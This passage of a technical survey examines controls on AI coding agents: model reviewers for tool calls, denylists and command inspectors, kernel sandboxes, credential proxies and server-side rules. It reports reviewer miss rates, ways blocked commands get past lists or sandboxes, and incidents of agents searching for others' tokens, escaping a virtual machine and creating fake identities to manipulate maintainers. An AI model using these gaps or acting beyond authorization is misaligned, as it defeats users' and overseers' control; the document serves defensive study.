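In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model makes most of the decisions about whether a tool call can run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without review. Edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect and undo later, also run without review. The second model reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

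The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations because they could lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and the tool results because planted instructions arrive through them. The reviewer judges whether the user authorized the action, a narrower question than whether the action would help with the task. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, doesn't authorize deleting branches on a shared server.

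This choice seems compatible with OpenAI's finding that monitors do better when they read the agent's reasoning, because the two monitors are meant to catch different problems. Reasoning helps reveal a plan that the agent's actions conceal. An overeager agent, which goes further than the user wanted in order to finish the job, has nothing to conceal, and its reasoning is a sincere argument for going ahead. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions.

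In each review, a model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans toward blocking. If it decides to block, the same model reconsiders with written reasoning.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick judgment only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The often-quoted figure that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions comes from the 17% miss rate in this table. It is based on only 52 real cases, of which the reviewer missed about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. It also has no mismatch between instruction and action to detect if an attacker has persuaded the user to type the harmful instruction. A wrongly blocked call does little damage, because the agent receives the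 reason and tries another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with human testers, far more than the testers did. But those commands were clearly dangerous, and a reviewer does worse when authorization is ambiguous. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% on 128 ambiguous permission scenarios. That figure is second-hand and comes from a test of only hard cases, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use.

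Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The reviewer accounts for little of this result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models with no permission checks.

OpenAI's Codex uses a reviewing model more sparingly. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent's sandbox and its limits stay the same, and the reviewer decides in the user's place only when the agent asks to do something outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how often the reviewer is needed with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent stayed inside the sandbox for 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way four times and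 stopped to ask the user three times.

In tests on artificial cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that followed a planted instruction to run outside code, expose a secret or upload data. These rates can't be compared with auto mode's 83%, which comes from real sessions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security, since their own testers found cases where it approved actions it should have denied. It also never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox.

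Both products depart from NVIDIA's principle that a risk estimate should never extend an agent's authority. When Auto-review approves a request, a model's judgment gives the agent access that the sandbox would have blocked. In practice, the alternative is often a tired user or no check at all, and a reviewing model is better than either. For changes to important production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

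### Permitted calls that do harm

A policy can correctly allow each tool call and still permit a leak. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example observed with Claude 4.5 Haiku. A developer asks the agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later to publish the project on GitHub. The agent copies the file with one tool and publishes the project with another. Users routinely need agents to do both, but the file contains a private key, so publishing the project makes the key public.

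To stop an agent from copying a key into a new file and then publishing that file, the policy engine has to record the copy and use that record when deciding whether to allow the publication. LivePI's engine approximates this by requiring review of any call that can send data once the session has accessed something sensitive. Labels like those in FIDES would be more precise if they followed the key into the new file. That is difficult when the agent copies files with shell commands, because FIDES labels everything a tool might have written to. An unrestricted shell can write to almost anything, so almost everything would be labeled.

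Adam and colleagues also show how a correct call can run a harmful tool. In their example, a tool called `write_file` is described as writing text to a file. It does that, but it also sends usage data to an outside server. The model chose the right tool, the arguments are fine and the policy allows writing files, but nobody approved sending the data. An engine that relies on the tool's description can't detect this.

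One way to control tool calls has two parts. A program first analyses the tool's source code and lists everything the tool might do, such as writing files or using the network. The tool's developer then wraps each of these operations in a small sandbox, which receives its limits with every call. In three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version, this approach allowed all the harmless versions and blocked all the harmful ones. A single fixed sandbox around all the tools made mistakes in every scenario. However, the approach works only if developers modify their tools, and the prototype can analyse only tools written in Rust.

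It also needs a policy, and Adam and colleagues assume that somebody has supplied one. Someone also has to write CaMeL's policy functions, label the data for FIDES and list the sensitive resources for LivePI's engine. Claude Code's auto mode comes with default rules, but it trusts only the current project until the user names other systems that belong to the organization. Researchers have built systems in which a language model drafts policies from the user's request, but the drafts can be wrong.

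### The three cases

Case A passes almost any control on tool calls, because the developer asked for the tests, `npm test` runs them, and no argument came from an untrusted source. Claude Code's auto mode would send the call to its reviewer, and one of the default rules is against running code from outside repositories. But the developer has asked for exactly that, and the reviewer doesn't receive the contents of the test script. A person asked to approve the call would have no more information. Careful handling of credentials is the best protection at this stage, because a script can't steal an SSH key stored out of its reach.

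In case B, the upload is visible in the call, and the outside address came from the README. The strict rule in FIDES would block the upload because the agent had read untrusted text before making the call. It would also block the legitimate setup steps, since they come from the same file, and the user would probably switch the rule off. The rule about readers fits better because it lets the agent follow the README but stops the private file from going to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. A reviewing model could reach the same decision without labels, since the user never mentioned the address.

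No attacker is involved in case C, so tracking untrusted data doesn't help. The colleague's token is genuine, and the package server is a proper place to send it. A fixed rule could stop the agent from opening credential files outside the project, but only if someone had written it in advance. Giving the agent a narrow credential isn't enough, because a broader one is on the same disk. A reviewing model is the most promising control here. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that met a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Auto mode's rules are meant to block such a search, but the reviewer missed 17% of overeager actions, the category that includes it.

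## Controls on commands and code

In most tool calls, each argument has one plain meaning, such as a recipient or a file name, so a policy engine can check it against a rule. In a call to a shell, a Python interpreter or a database, the argument is a program. The SQL statement `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 7` removes one row, but without the `WHERE` clause it removes every row in the table. A Python program can compute the name of the file it deletes, so the name may not appear in the program's text.

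Controls at this stage use static inspection, which means checking a program before it runs. This can stop a harmful command before it has any effect, but it relies on predicting the effect from the program's text, which may not show what the program will do.

### From word lists to syntax trees

The simplest inspection checks each command against a denylist of commands to block and an allowlist of commands to run, and a person or a model decides about the rest. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code itself enforces these lists, so no instruction to the model can change what they allow. But the lists match the wording of a command, and many differently worded commands can have the same effect.

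In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) measured how often denylists leave such gaps. They collected 1,709 lists from public projects that use Claude Code, Codex or the open-source agent OpenCode. If a list blocked at least one command for a file operation, such as reading or deleting, they assumed that its author wanted to block the whole operation. A language model proposed other commands with the same effect, and they ran each one in a sandbox to confirm that effect. Depending on the operation, 69.0–98.6% of the lists that blocked at least one command for it missed at least one other. A list would have needed 217 more entries on average to block every command they found for reading files.

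The assumption about people who block commands may overstate the problem, because someone who blocks the usual delete command may only want to prevent a common accident. But the model can't have found every alternative, which could understate it. Chen and Lin conclude that people who block commands overlook less familiar ones and deliberately leave versatile ones unblocked because they need them for other work.

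An allowlist fails more safely, because forgetting to list a command leads to a question instead of damage. But combined commands can still get past it. A rule that allows any text beginning with `npm test` also allows `npm test && git push`, which runs the tests and then publishes the code. A parser solves this by turning the text into a syntax tree, which records where each command begins and ends and how the commands connect. OpenAI's Codex splits simple chains this way, checks each command against its rules and applies the strictest result.

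### Normalizing and scoring

The shell accepts many spellings of one command, including unusual quotation marks and encoded text. A normalizer rewrites these as plain commands so that the rules can recognize them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, combined normalizing with parsing and a reviewing model:

1. Rewrite the command in a standard form without running any of it.
2. Parse it and give it four scores from 0 to 1, for the type of command (c), the files it touches (f), known dangerous patterns (d) and suspicious structure (s).
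3. Calculate a total of 0.3c + 0.3f + 0.3d + 0.1s.
4. Allow the command if the total is below 0.15, and block it at 0.35 or above. In between, block it if one piece of evidence is strong enough, such as access to a file of secrets. Otherwise, ask a language model.

In one example, a command sets a script to run when the shell closes. It scores 0.6 for its type and zero for everything else, so its total is 0.18. The model then reviews and blocks it.

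On a test set of 549 commands, CARE caught 75.9% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 0.9% of the safe ones. It took an average of 2.3 milliseconds per command. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop about 76 of them, miss 24 and block about 90 safe commands.

### AgentTrust

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) checks commands using text patterns instead of a syntax tree. It applies nine kinds of rewriting to reveal disguised commands, then compares the original and every rewritten version against 42 risk patterns and 170 rules. The most severe result determines the verdict, which is allow, warn, block or review. AgentTrust can also suggest a safer command, and it checks for seven sequences of actions, such as reading a secret, encoding it and sending it out.

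Yang tested the system on 630 scenarios: 344 labeled dangerous, 98 moderate risk and 188 safe. The system's verdict matched the label in 96.7% of them, but a separate comparison in the same paper gives 95.4% for the same scenarios.

Neither figure comes from a held-out test, which uses only cases that played no part in building the system. Yang wrote the scenarios after freezing an earlier set of rules, but when a scenario exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. The score therefore includes scenarios that Yang had revised the rules to handle, and AgentTrust would probably do worse on unfamiliar commands. Yang acknowledges this and makes no claim about performance on unseen cases.

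Comparisons between versions of the system are more informative. Without the normalizer, the share of dangerous actions that AgentTrust allowed or only warned about rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. Switching off the sequence detector changed nothing, because Yang tested each scenario alone and there were no sequences to detect.

### When a model reviews the command

A reviewing model can recognize a danger that no rule describes, but its effect depends on which verdicts it is allowed to change. In the version of AgentTrust that combines rules with a model, the model reviews everything the rules don't block and can only make a verdict stricter. This cut the share of dangerous actions that were missed from 6.4% to 0.3%, but raised the share of safe actions that were flagged from 2.1% to 4.8%.

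CARE's model has the opposite role. It reviews borderline commands that the rules alone would block, so it can only let more through. On the main test set, it released three harmless file transfers and no dangerous commands. It did much worse on 600 commands that an AI coding model had written in response to harmful requests. With no guard, 74.8% of these commands ran successfully in a test container. CARE's rules alone reduced that to 37.3%, but adding the reviewing model raised it to 52.5%. The same Qwen model wrote and reviewed the commands, which Liu and colleagues suggest may explain why it approved so many. These results support NVIDIA's advice to let a risk estimate reduce an agent's authority but never extend it.

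### Case A: what "npm test" leaves out

In case A, the user asks for the tests, the agent runs `npm test`, and the test script steals an SSH key. Suppose the project's `package.json` file contains these lines, where `test-helper` stands for any outside package:

```
"scripts": { "test": "node test.js" },
"devDependencies": { "test-helper": "^2.1.0" }
```

A harmless project and a malicious one can both contain these lines, and the agent runs `npm test` in both. No list, parser, normalizer or model that receives only that command can distinguish the two projects.

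To find the theft, an inspector has to follow the code from file to file. The `package.json` file leads to `test.js`, which may load `test-helper`, which may load dozens of other packages. The version range `^2.1.0` also accepts later releases below 3.0.0. Unless a lock file fixes the exact version, two developers who install the same project a week apart can get different code. The malicious node-ipc releases of May 2026 hid their code in a package of this kind.

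Even a complete copy of the installed files may not be enough, because a running test can start child processes, including programs that it downloads or writes after the inspector has read the files. The agent's logs can miss child processes too. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a kernel monitor reconstructed a chain of processes, linked through a file, that was missing from the application's own record.

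High scores for command inspectors are little evidence that they would stop the theft in case A. Their designers generally treat running tests as safe, so an inspector that allowed the theft would be counted as correct. Yang's prompt for the reviewing model lists running tests as a safe task, and one of AgentTrust's automated checks requires it to allow `python3 -m pytest`, a common way to run tests in Python. Liu and colleagues label `pip install -r requirements.txt` as safe, although it installs whatever packages the file names. These labels are reasonable for a tool that developers will accept, since an agent that can't run tests is of little use.

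`npm test` is more accurately labeled "runs unknown code". Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of commands that can run arbitrary code, and a user's allowlist can't approve these in advance. Chen and Lin found that the list included `npm run`, Python and the common shells, but omitted a standard Unix program that can run other code. They reported the omission to Anthropic. When a command is labeled as running unknown code, an operator can limit what the program can access instead of guessing what it will do.

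### Why inspection can't be complete

Rice's theorem (1953) limits even an inspector that has every file. Informally, no program can correctly decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a certain way, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever send the SSH key. For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P in a simulation with no network access and then sends the key. Q sends the key exactly when P finishes. If such a checker existed, it could therefore determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

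The theorem rules out a checker that always gives an answer and is never wrong. It allows a checker that is right about many programs, or one that blocks every program it can't prove harmless, including some that are harmless. An operator can also avoid the problem by restricting the language. If an agent may only fill in values in ten fixed database queries, a person can review all ten in advance. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions about the text itself, such as whether a file contains a certain address.

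Inspection is also incomplete because the program can change between the check and the moment it runs, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In case A, a `pretest` script could replace `test.js` after an inspector approves it but before npm runs the test. File paths have a similar weakness because of symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. A link inside an approved folder can lead outside it, so Anthropic, in its account of Claude Cowork, advises following links before checking a path. CARE does this too, but somebody could still change the link after the check, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that CARE protects against that.

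The remedy is to run exactly what the inspector checked. An operator can copy the project to a read-only folder, inspect the copy and run the tests from there. This doesn't cover code that the program downloads while running, or remote tools, which their owners can change after the user approves them.

### Code that ran before the user agreed

Inspection and approval can only stop code that hasn't run yet. Claude Code reads a settings file from the project folder, which can define hooks, commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments. When a user opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of ways for a project's code to run before the user had agreed. The model hadn't requested these commands, so controls on its tool calls didn't apply. The trust prompt should have stopped them,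 but the harness had already acted on the project's files.

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe three vulnerabilities that the security company Check Point reported. Only two of them took effect before the user answered the prompt:

| Reported in 2025 | What happened | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | Hooks ran after the user accepted the prompt, but without the separate approval that its wording suggested | August 26 |
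| September 3 | Commands for starting the project's MCP servers ran before the user could read the prompt | September 22 |
| October 28 | Claude Code could send the user's API key to an address chosen by the project before the user answered | December 28 |

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the September vulnerability 8.7 out of 10 for severity.

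Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* reports further cases involving project settings and the configuration of Git, the version control program. An early update stopped Claude Code from running one Git command before the prompt, but Claude Code still ran several others. Anthropic had fixed these cases by December 16, 2025.

The lasting repair was to make Claude Code wait until the user accepts the prompt before it parses or runs the project's configuration. This also protects against dangerous settings that nobody has thought to list, but it doesn't help a user who trusts a malicious project.

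### Where static inspection helps

Static inspection works well against accidents. An agent that mistakes the home folder for a temporary one will usually write an ordinary delete command, which a short rule can catch. The check is also fast and consistent. CARE's rules alone take about a third of a millisecond. Agents with the full CARE system completed 65.3% of tasks of up to five turns, the same share as agents with no guard.

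Inspection can also sort commands by how much protection they need. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes rules that let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, while specific dangerous ones need approval or can't run at all. A database operator can similarly require a person to review statements that delete data. But a query that appears only to read data may call a function stored in the database, and that function's code doesn't appear in the query, just as the test script doesn't appear in `npm test`.

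### Cases B and C

In case B, the upload command includes both the private file's name and the outside address. CARE's rules would block it if the file were an SSH key or another known secret. They might allow the upload of an ordinary-looking customer list, because CARE receives neither the user's request nor the README. If the README instead contained an instruction to run a setup script that performed the upload, the inspector would have the same difficulty as in case A.

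In case C, as with tool calls, a rule about credential files could stop the search for a token, but the download that follows looks normal. Gaps in a denylist matter here even without an attacker, because an agent trying to finish its task may replace a blocked command with another that has the same effect. The operating system can protect the credential files whichever command the agent tries.

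## Controls on execution

Once a program is running, the kernel can refuse any system call it makes, whatever the command looked like. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends enforcing limits at this level because a harness that checks tool calls has no control over the subprocesses a command starts, whereas operating-system rules apply to every process in the sandbox. But a system call contains almost no information about why the program made it.

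### How a sandbox confines a process

Suppose the test script in case A tries to open the developer's SSH key. Its system call consists of a number identifying the operation and a few arguments. One argument is the memory address of the file's name, not the name itself.

Seccomp, a Linux feature, runs a small filter on each system call a process makes. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes a filter that receives the call's number and raw arguments but can't read the memory an argument points to. It can therefore block an operation entirely, such as opening files, but it can't allow one file and block another. This limit is deliberate, because another thread could change the file's name after the filter had read it. According to the documentation, system call filtering "isn't a sandbox". It is meant to reduce the kernel code a program can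 reach, which leaves an attacker fewer bugs to exploit.

Landlock, another Linux feature, can protect the key. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes rules that cover a folder and everything inside it, such as read-only access to `/usr`. Landlock can also restrict network ports, but not host names, so it can't distinguish a package server from an attacker's server on the same port. Any process can restrict itself without administrator rights, and its child processes inherit the restrictions. A process can add restrictions later but never remove them, so a test script can't loosen limits that the harness set before starting it.

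Bubblewrap hides files instead of refusing access to them. According to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, it starts a program with an empty file system, and the operator adds only the folders the program needs. It can also give the program a separate network and a separate list of processes. The bubblewrap project describes its software as a toolkit, not a finished sandbox, so the protection depends on the options the operator chooses. On macOS, Seatbelt does a similar job with a profile of allow and deny rules that the kernel enforces.

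A container packages a program with its own files, but every container on a machine uses the host's kernel. gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program, handles the container's system calls, and makes only a limited set of its own to the host. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and its programs reach the host only through simulated hardware. Firecracker, which Amazon uses in its cloud services, runs stripped-down virtual machines called microVMs, which have few simulated devices for an attacker to target.

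### What an attacker must break

| Mechanism | What an attacker must break | Approximate startup time | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap or Seatbelt | The host's kernel, or a gap in the rules | 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Uses the tools already on the computer, but some fail under the limits |
| Container | The host's kernel, or a gap in the settings | 300 ms | Needs a prepared image of the files |
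| gVisor | gVisor's kernel, then the host's | 200 ms | Some build tools run slowly or fail |
| MicroVM | The virtual machine software or the host's kernel, usually after the guest's kernel | 100 ms | Needs hardware support for virtualization |
| Full virtual machine | The same, but with more simulated devices to attack | Longer, for a full boot | Runs most software |

The startup times come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026). Seatbelt is the hardest to rank because its position depends on the attack. *SideKernel* (2026) accepts that microVMs isolate programs better than containers do, but points out that Seatbelt combines a shared kernel with detailed rules inside that kernel.

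In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products on one Linux server. Firecracker's seccomp filter allowed 55 different system calls to the host, and gVisor's allowed 84. The container product had no such filter. They also ran 28 tests to see what information about the host a program in the sandbox could read. The container leaked 10 items, including the serial numbers of the host's disks, while gVisor leaked two and Firecracker none. This container product switches off Docker's usual protections, so the results make containers in general look somewhat worse than they are.

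A sandbox's security also depends on its default settings and how quickly it receives security fixes. One of the three microVM products left a powerful virtualization feature available to programs inside the guest by default. Products differed in how quickly they adopted security fixes, from the same day to more than 471 days. Andronchik and Lokhmakov don't rank the products overall because operators face different threats.

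### What the limits cost

Wang and Zheng note that one task may run short commands dozens of times a minute. Starting a new container for each of 30 commands would add about 9 seconds, compared with about 0.9 seconds for bubblewrap. An operator can avoid most of this delay by using one container for the whole session, but old files and credentials then build up inside it, so NVIDIA recommends rebuilding sandboxes regularly. NVIDIA also considers the overhead of virtualization modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

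Compatibility is often the larger problem. In Claude Code's sandbox, Docker doesn't work, and most database programs can't connect even to an approved host because they ignore the proxy that handles network traffic. A user can exclude a command from the sandbox, but it then runs with the user's full access. Docker recommends a microVM for autonomous agents that need many of Docker's features, according to Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed*.

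Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured what strict limits do to an agent's work. They gave 12 coding agents the same 89 tasks under three policies. The strictest removed administrator rights, made most of the file system read-only and allowed connections only to listed hosts. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they discovered them when an action failed. Every agent completed fewer tasks, with losses of 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16% to 167%. The agents with the smallest and largest cost increases show how differently the limits can affect performance:

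| Agent | Measure | No limits | No administrator rights | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | Successful runs | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| | Cost of all 89 tasks | $13.28 | $14.25 | $15.41 |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | Successful runs | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |
| | Cost of all 89 tasks | $46.20 | $81.59 | $123.49 |

For both agents, losing administrator rights caused most of the drop in success rate, and the file and network limits changed it little. Each figure comes from three runs per task, so the small rise in Grok's last figure may be chance. At least 82 of the 89 tasks were still possible under the strictest policy. The other seven can explain at most 7.9 points of any agent's loss, so much of the larger losses came from how agents responded to blocked actions. They tended to keep trying until time ran out or to finish with a wrong solution.

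Many harness builders leave sandboxing to others. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that built-in sandboxes take thousands of lines of code. Codex and Gemini CLI have one, and Claude Code offers one as an option. The developers of another agent, Pi, rejected a partial sandbox because users could easily mistake it for a real security boundary.

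### Case A: refusing the read and the connection

We can follow the attempted theft step by step using Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's sandbox. The sandbox is off by default, so we assume the developer has turned it on.

1. The agent runs `npm test`. npm starts the test script, and both run inside the sandbox along with anything the script starts.
2. The script asks to open the key. By default this succeeds, because sandboxed commands can read most of the computer and the sandbox has no built-in list of credential files. If the developer has denied access to the `.ssh` folder, the operating system refuses and the script never receives the key.
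3. The script tries to connect to the attacker's server. On Linux, its separate network has no connection to the outside. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to Claude Code's proxy. A direct connection therefore fails on either system.
4. The script asks the proxy to connect. The list of allowed hosts starts out empty, so Claude Code normally asks the user about the new host. With a strict allowlist, the proxy refuses without asking.

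With the default settings, the theft fails only if the user rejects the network connection. If the test then fails, the model may try to run the same command outside the sandbox. This usually requires approval, but a rule that always allows `npm test` also allows the retry, which would give the script access to both the key and the network. Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if a program required for sandboxing is missing.

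The developer can close these gaps by denying access to the key, using a strict allowlist, turning off retries outside the sandbox, and making Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start. The operating system enforces its rules reliably with or without these settings, but the rules cover every shell command the agent runs only when the settings are in place.

### Why file and network limits need each other

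Without a network limit, a script can send out any file it can read, including private project files that the agent needs for its work. Without a file limit, it can change files that other programs rely on. If it adds a malicious line to a shell's startup file, that line runs outside the sandbox, with full network access, the next time the user opens a terminal. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* therefore calls for both limits. Claude Code's sandbox also blocks changes to its own settings and to certain startup files, even inside the project folder.

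NVIDIA's mandatory controls cover network connections, writes outside the project and writes to configuration files. NVIDIA recommends limits on reading files but doesn't require them. Leaving them optional makes sense if network access is tightly limited, because reading a key does little harm if the script can't send it anywhere. But data could leave through any approved host, as the upload from Claude Cowork showed, and blocking the read protects the key whichever hosts are approved.

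The proxy also has limited information. It gets the host name from the connecting program, and it can decrypt requests only if programs in the sandbox trust its certificate. Wang and Zheng argue that even an accurate host name is often too broad a basis for access rules, since one service can hold both the user's account and an attacker's. Their sandbox can restrict web requests by type and by path within a site.

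Sandlock can also change the limits during a task. Installing packages requires network access, but running the tests often doesn't, so Sandlock can cut off the network when the test program starts. In case A, the script then couldn't send the key to any host. This wouldn't help if the malicious code ran during installation.

An internal test by Anthropic in February 2026 shows why these limits shouldn't depend on the model's judgment. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions but included a step to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The action matched the user's request, but a rule against reading the credentials or connecting to that address would still have blocked it.

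### Keeping credentials outside

A stronger protection is to keep the real credential out of the sandbox. The program inside puts a meaningless placeholder in its requests. A proxy outside the sandbox checks the destination and replaces the placeholder with the real credential. If a script steals the placeholder, the attacker still doesn't have the credential.

*Tracekit Box* (2026), a system that runs each agent job in its own microVM, uses this method. Its proxy adds the real credential only to requests for specific hosts, and only in one fixed part of each request. It also removes the credential from any reply, so a server can't accidentally reveal it to the program.

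The program can't copy the credential but can still use it through the proxy. If a token allows the developer to publish packages, a malicious script in the sandbox may be able to publish one too. The proxy can limit this by checking what each request does. For Claude Code's web version, Anthropic built a proxy that checks that a code upload goes to the permitted branch before adding the user's GitHub credential.

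This design is harder to use with SSH keys, because Claude Code's proxy can only replace a placeholder inside a web request. If the developer hides the key files, Git may be unable to connect over SSH from inside the sandbox. The developer can switch the project to HTTPS, which uses a token that the proxy can supply.

### Why stopping a process can come too late

Some security software watches processes and kills those that do something suspicious. This prevents damage only if the software kills the process in time. A seccomp filter can refuse a system call or kill the process before the call takes effect. It can also log the call and let it proceed, but then anyone reading the log learns of any damage only after it has happened.

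Cui and colleagues describe scripts that finish within milliseconds, before a monitor next checks the list of running processes. If a monitor checks once a second and a script runs for 5 milliseconds, the chance that a check catches it running is about 0.5%. A monitor that records every system call would capture the script's actions, but interpreting them still takes time, particularly if a language model does it. By then the script can have sent out an SSH key, which is only a few kilobytes, and the developer has to replace the key. Killing a process is more useful against a longer attack, such as one that deletes thousands of files, because it can save the files not yet deleted.

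### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation in each of its three main agent products.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Seatbelt or bubblewrap sandbox on the user's computer | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Startup cost | Starting a container | Low | Booting a full virtual machine |
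| What the user has to judge | Nothing | Shell commands | Nothing |
| What a compromised agent could damage | Temporary files on the server | The project folder | The folders the user has shared |

On claude.ai, the agent's files last for one session and its code can't reach the user's computer, so it can do little damage. The agent is also less useful, because it can't access the user's own files.

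Claude Code needs that access. Anthropic first relied on user approval, reasoning that developers can read shell commands, and added the sandbox in response to approval fatigue. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that the sandbox had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped. The table's last row understates the risk to privacy, because by default a command can read files far outside the project folder.

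Claude Cowork is for office workers, who may not be able to judge a shell command, so Anthropic chose a boundary that doesn't depend on approvals, a virtual machine. It contains only the folders the user has shared, and the user can make a folder read-only or allow changes but not deletions. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so nothing outside could grant an exception. But the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out and kept code execution inside, a change it considers minor for security. Local MCP servers also run outside, so the virtual machine doesn't restrict them.

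The virtual machine hides what Claude Cowork does inside it from the endpoint detection software that companies use to catch attacks. This software monitors the files and processes on an employee's machine, but Claude Cowork appears only as a single virtual machine process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but this isn't live monitoring. Installing a monitor inside the virtual machine would make the activity there visible but expose the monitor to tampering, the trade-off that Garfinkel and Rosenblum described.

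### Virtual machines and cyber-capable models

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the standard isolation software in its products had been dependable and that the failures had come from its own additions. Later that year, however, in a test by the security company Trail of Bits, researcher Artem Dinaburg asked a preview version of GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out of an ordinary virtual machine. The model escaped repeatedly, even after Dinaburg had updated the software, according to SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test*.

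*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a test report's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. In the report's Firecracker test, quoted in a reader's comment there, the model froze the machine but didn't escape, though the report says it might have with more time.

This was one model with explicit instructions to escape. A coding agent normally has no such goal, and a script like the one in case A needs only the permissions it already has. But an operator who runs a model with these skills can't rely on an ordinary virtual machine to contain it. The report recommends isolation software built for security, with as few features, credentials and network permissions as possible. It also recommends logging, active monitoring, time limits and a fresh environment for each use. SC Media adds rapid patching, a standard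 that some of the products Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined would not meet. None of these measures protects a service that the virtual machine is allowed to contact, which was the weak point in OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

### Cases B and C

In case B, the README's upload step reaches the operating system as a request to read a project file and a request to connect to a host. If the host isn't on the allowed list, the upload fails whatever the reason for it. If the host is on the list, the requests look the same as if the user had asked for the upload. *AgentKernel* makes the same point about writing files, so it derives its kernel rules from the agent's intent.

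In case C, blocking reads outside the project would keep the agent from finding the colleague's token if the token is stored elsewhere on the disk. But if the token is in one of the project's own configuration files, the agent is allowed to read it, and the package server is an approved destination. The kernel checks whether the developer's account may open the file but doesn't check whose token the file contains, although the package server has a record of the token's owner.

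## Controls on real-world effects

In case C, the package server records who owns the colleague's token, so a rule on that server can block the download even if the harness and the sandbox allowed it. This is a resource-side control, a rule that the system being acted on enforces. Such a control can refuse an action, delay it, limit its size or reverse it. If the rule covers every route into the system, the agent can't avoid it by switching tools.

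### Refusing, limiting and delaying

A code host usually keeps a project's official version on a main branch. With branch protection, the host rejects direct changes to that branch. The developer or agent has to put the change on a separate branch and request a merge. The host can refuse the merge until the tests pass and a second person approves. It applies the same rule whether the request comes from a shell command, an MCP server or someone with a stolen key. However, hosts often let administrators bypass the rule, so an agent with an administrator's token may be able to bypass it too.

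A second approval adds no protection if one agent controls both accounts. During AISI's July 2026 test, models created fake GitHub identities and manipulated project maintainers, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A project owner should therefore accept approvals only from named people whose credentials the agent can't reach.

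Databases can apply a rule to each row of a table. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, these two statements limit people to their own reservations:

```
ALTER TABLE reservations ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_rows ON reservations
  USING (member = current_user);
```

PostgreSQL then adds the condition `member = current_user` to every query. If an agent logs in as Dana and runs `DELETE FROM reservations` without a `WHERE` clause, it deletes only Dana's reservations. The policy doesn't restrict superusers or, by default, the table's owner. It also fails to separate customers if a web application uses one shared database account for all of them, as many do.

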